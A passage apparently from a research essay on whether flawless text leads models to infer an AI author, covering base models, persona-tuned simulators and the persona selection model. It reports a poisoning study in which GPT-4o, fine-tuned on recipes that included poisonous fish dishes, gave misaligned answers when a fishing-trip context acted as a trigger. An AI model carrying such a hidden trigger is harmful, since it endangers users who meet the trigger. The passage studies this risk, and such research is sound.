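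The risk is greater if developers later train a model on answers that users accepted. Mixing in good examples may not remove this risk. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Developers who tolerate imperfect answers should therefore correct harmful errors before training on those answers.

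### Where the original concern still applies

The concern about error-free text applies most to base models, because they have no fixed character and must infer an author from the text. It may also apply to an assistant's underlying model when someone uses it outside the chat format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without marking them as a user's message. The model produced what looked like the rest of a programming file, much as a base model might. But an assistant's underlying model doesn't always behave like a base model. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a list of instructions for making anthrax, again outside a chat, it always changed the subject.

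The concern probably also applies to models tuned to imitate people, such as the simulated customer trained on real service conversations. This tuning should make an AI author very improbable, but an extreme request could outweigh it. If the model starts with a 0.1% probability of an AI author, an error-free short review hardly changes that probability. An error-free research paper could raise it to 39%, using the earlier upper estimate of 640 for the likelihood ratio. Nobody seems to have tested whether such models switch to an AI author when a request becomes too demanding for a person.

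If the persona selection model is right, an ordinary assistant asked to write like a human expert is still writing as the Assistant, and the expert is a character the Assistant is imitating. Flawless work may make the imitation less convincing, but it doesn't replace the Assistant with a more dangerous AI.
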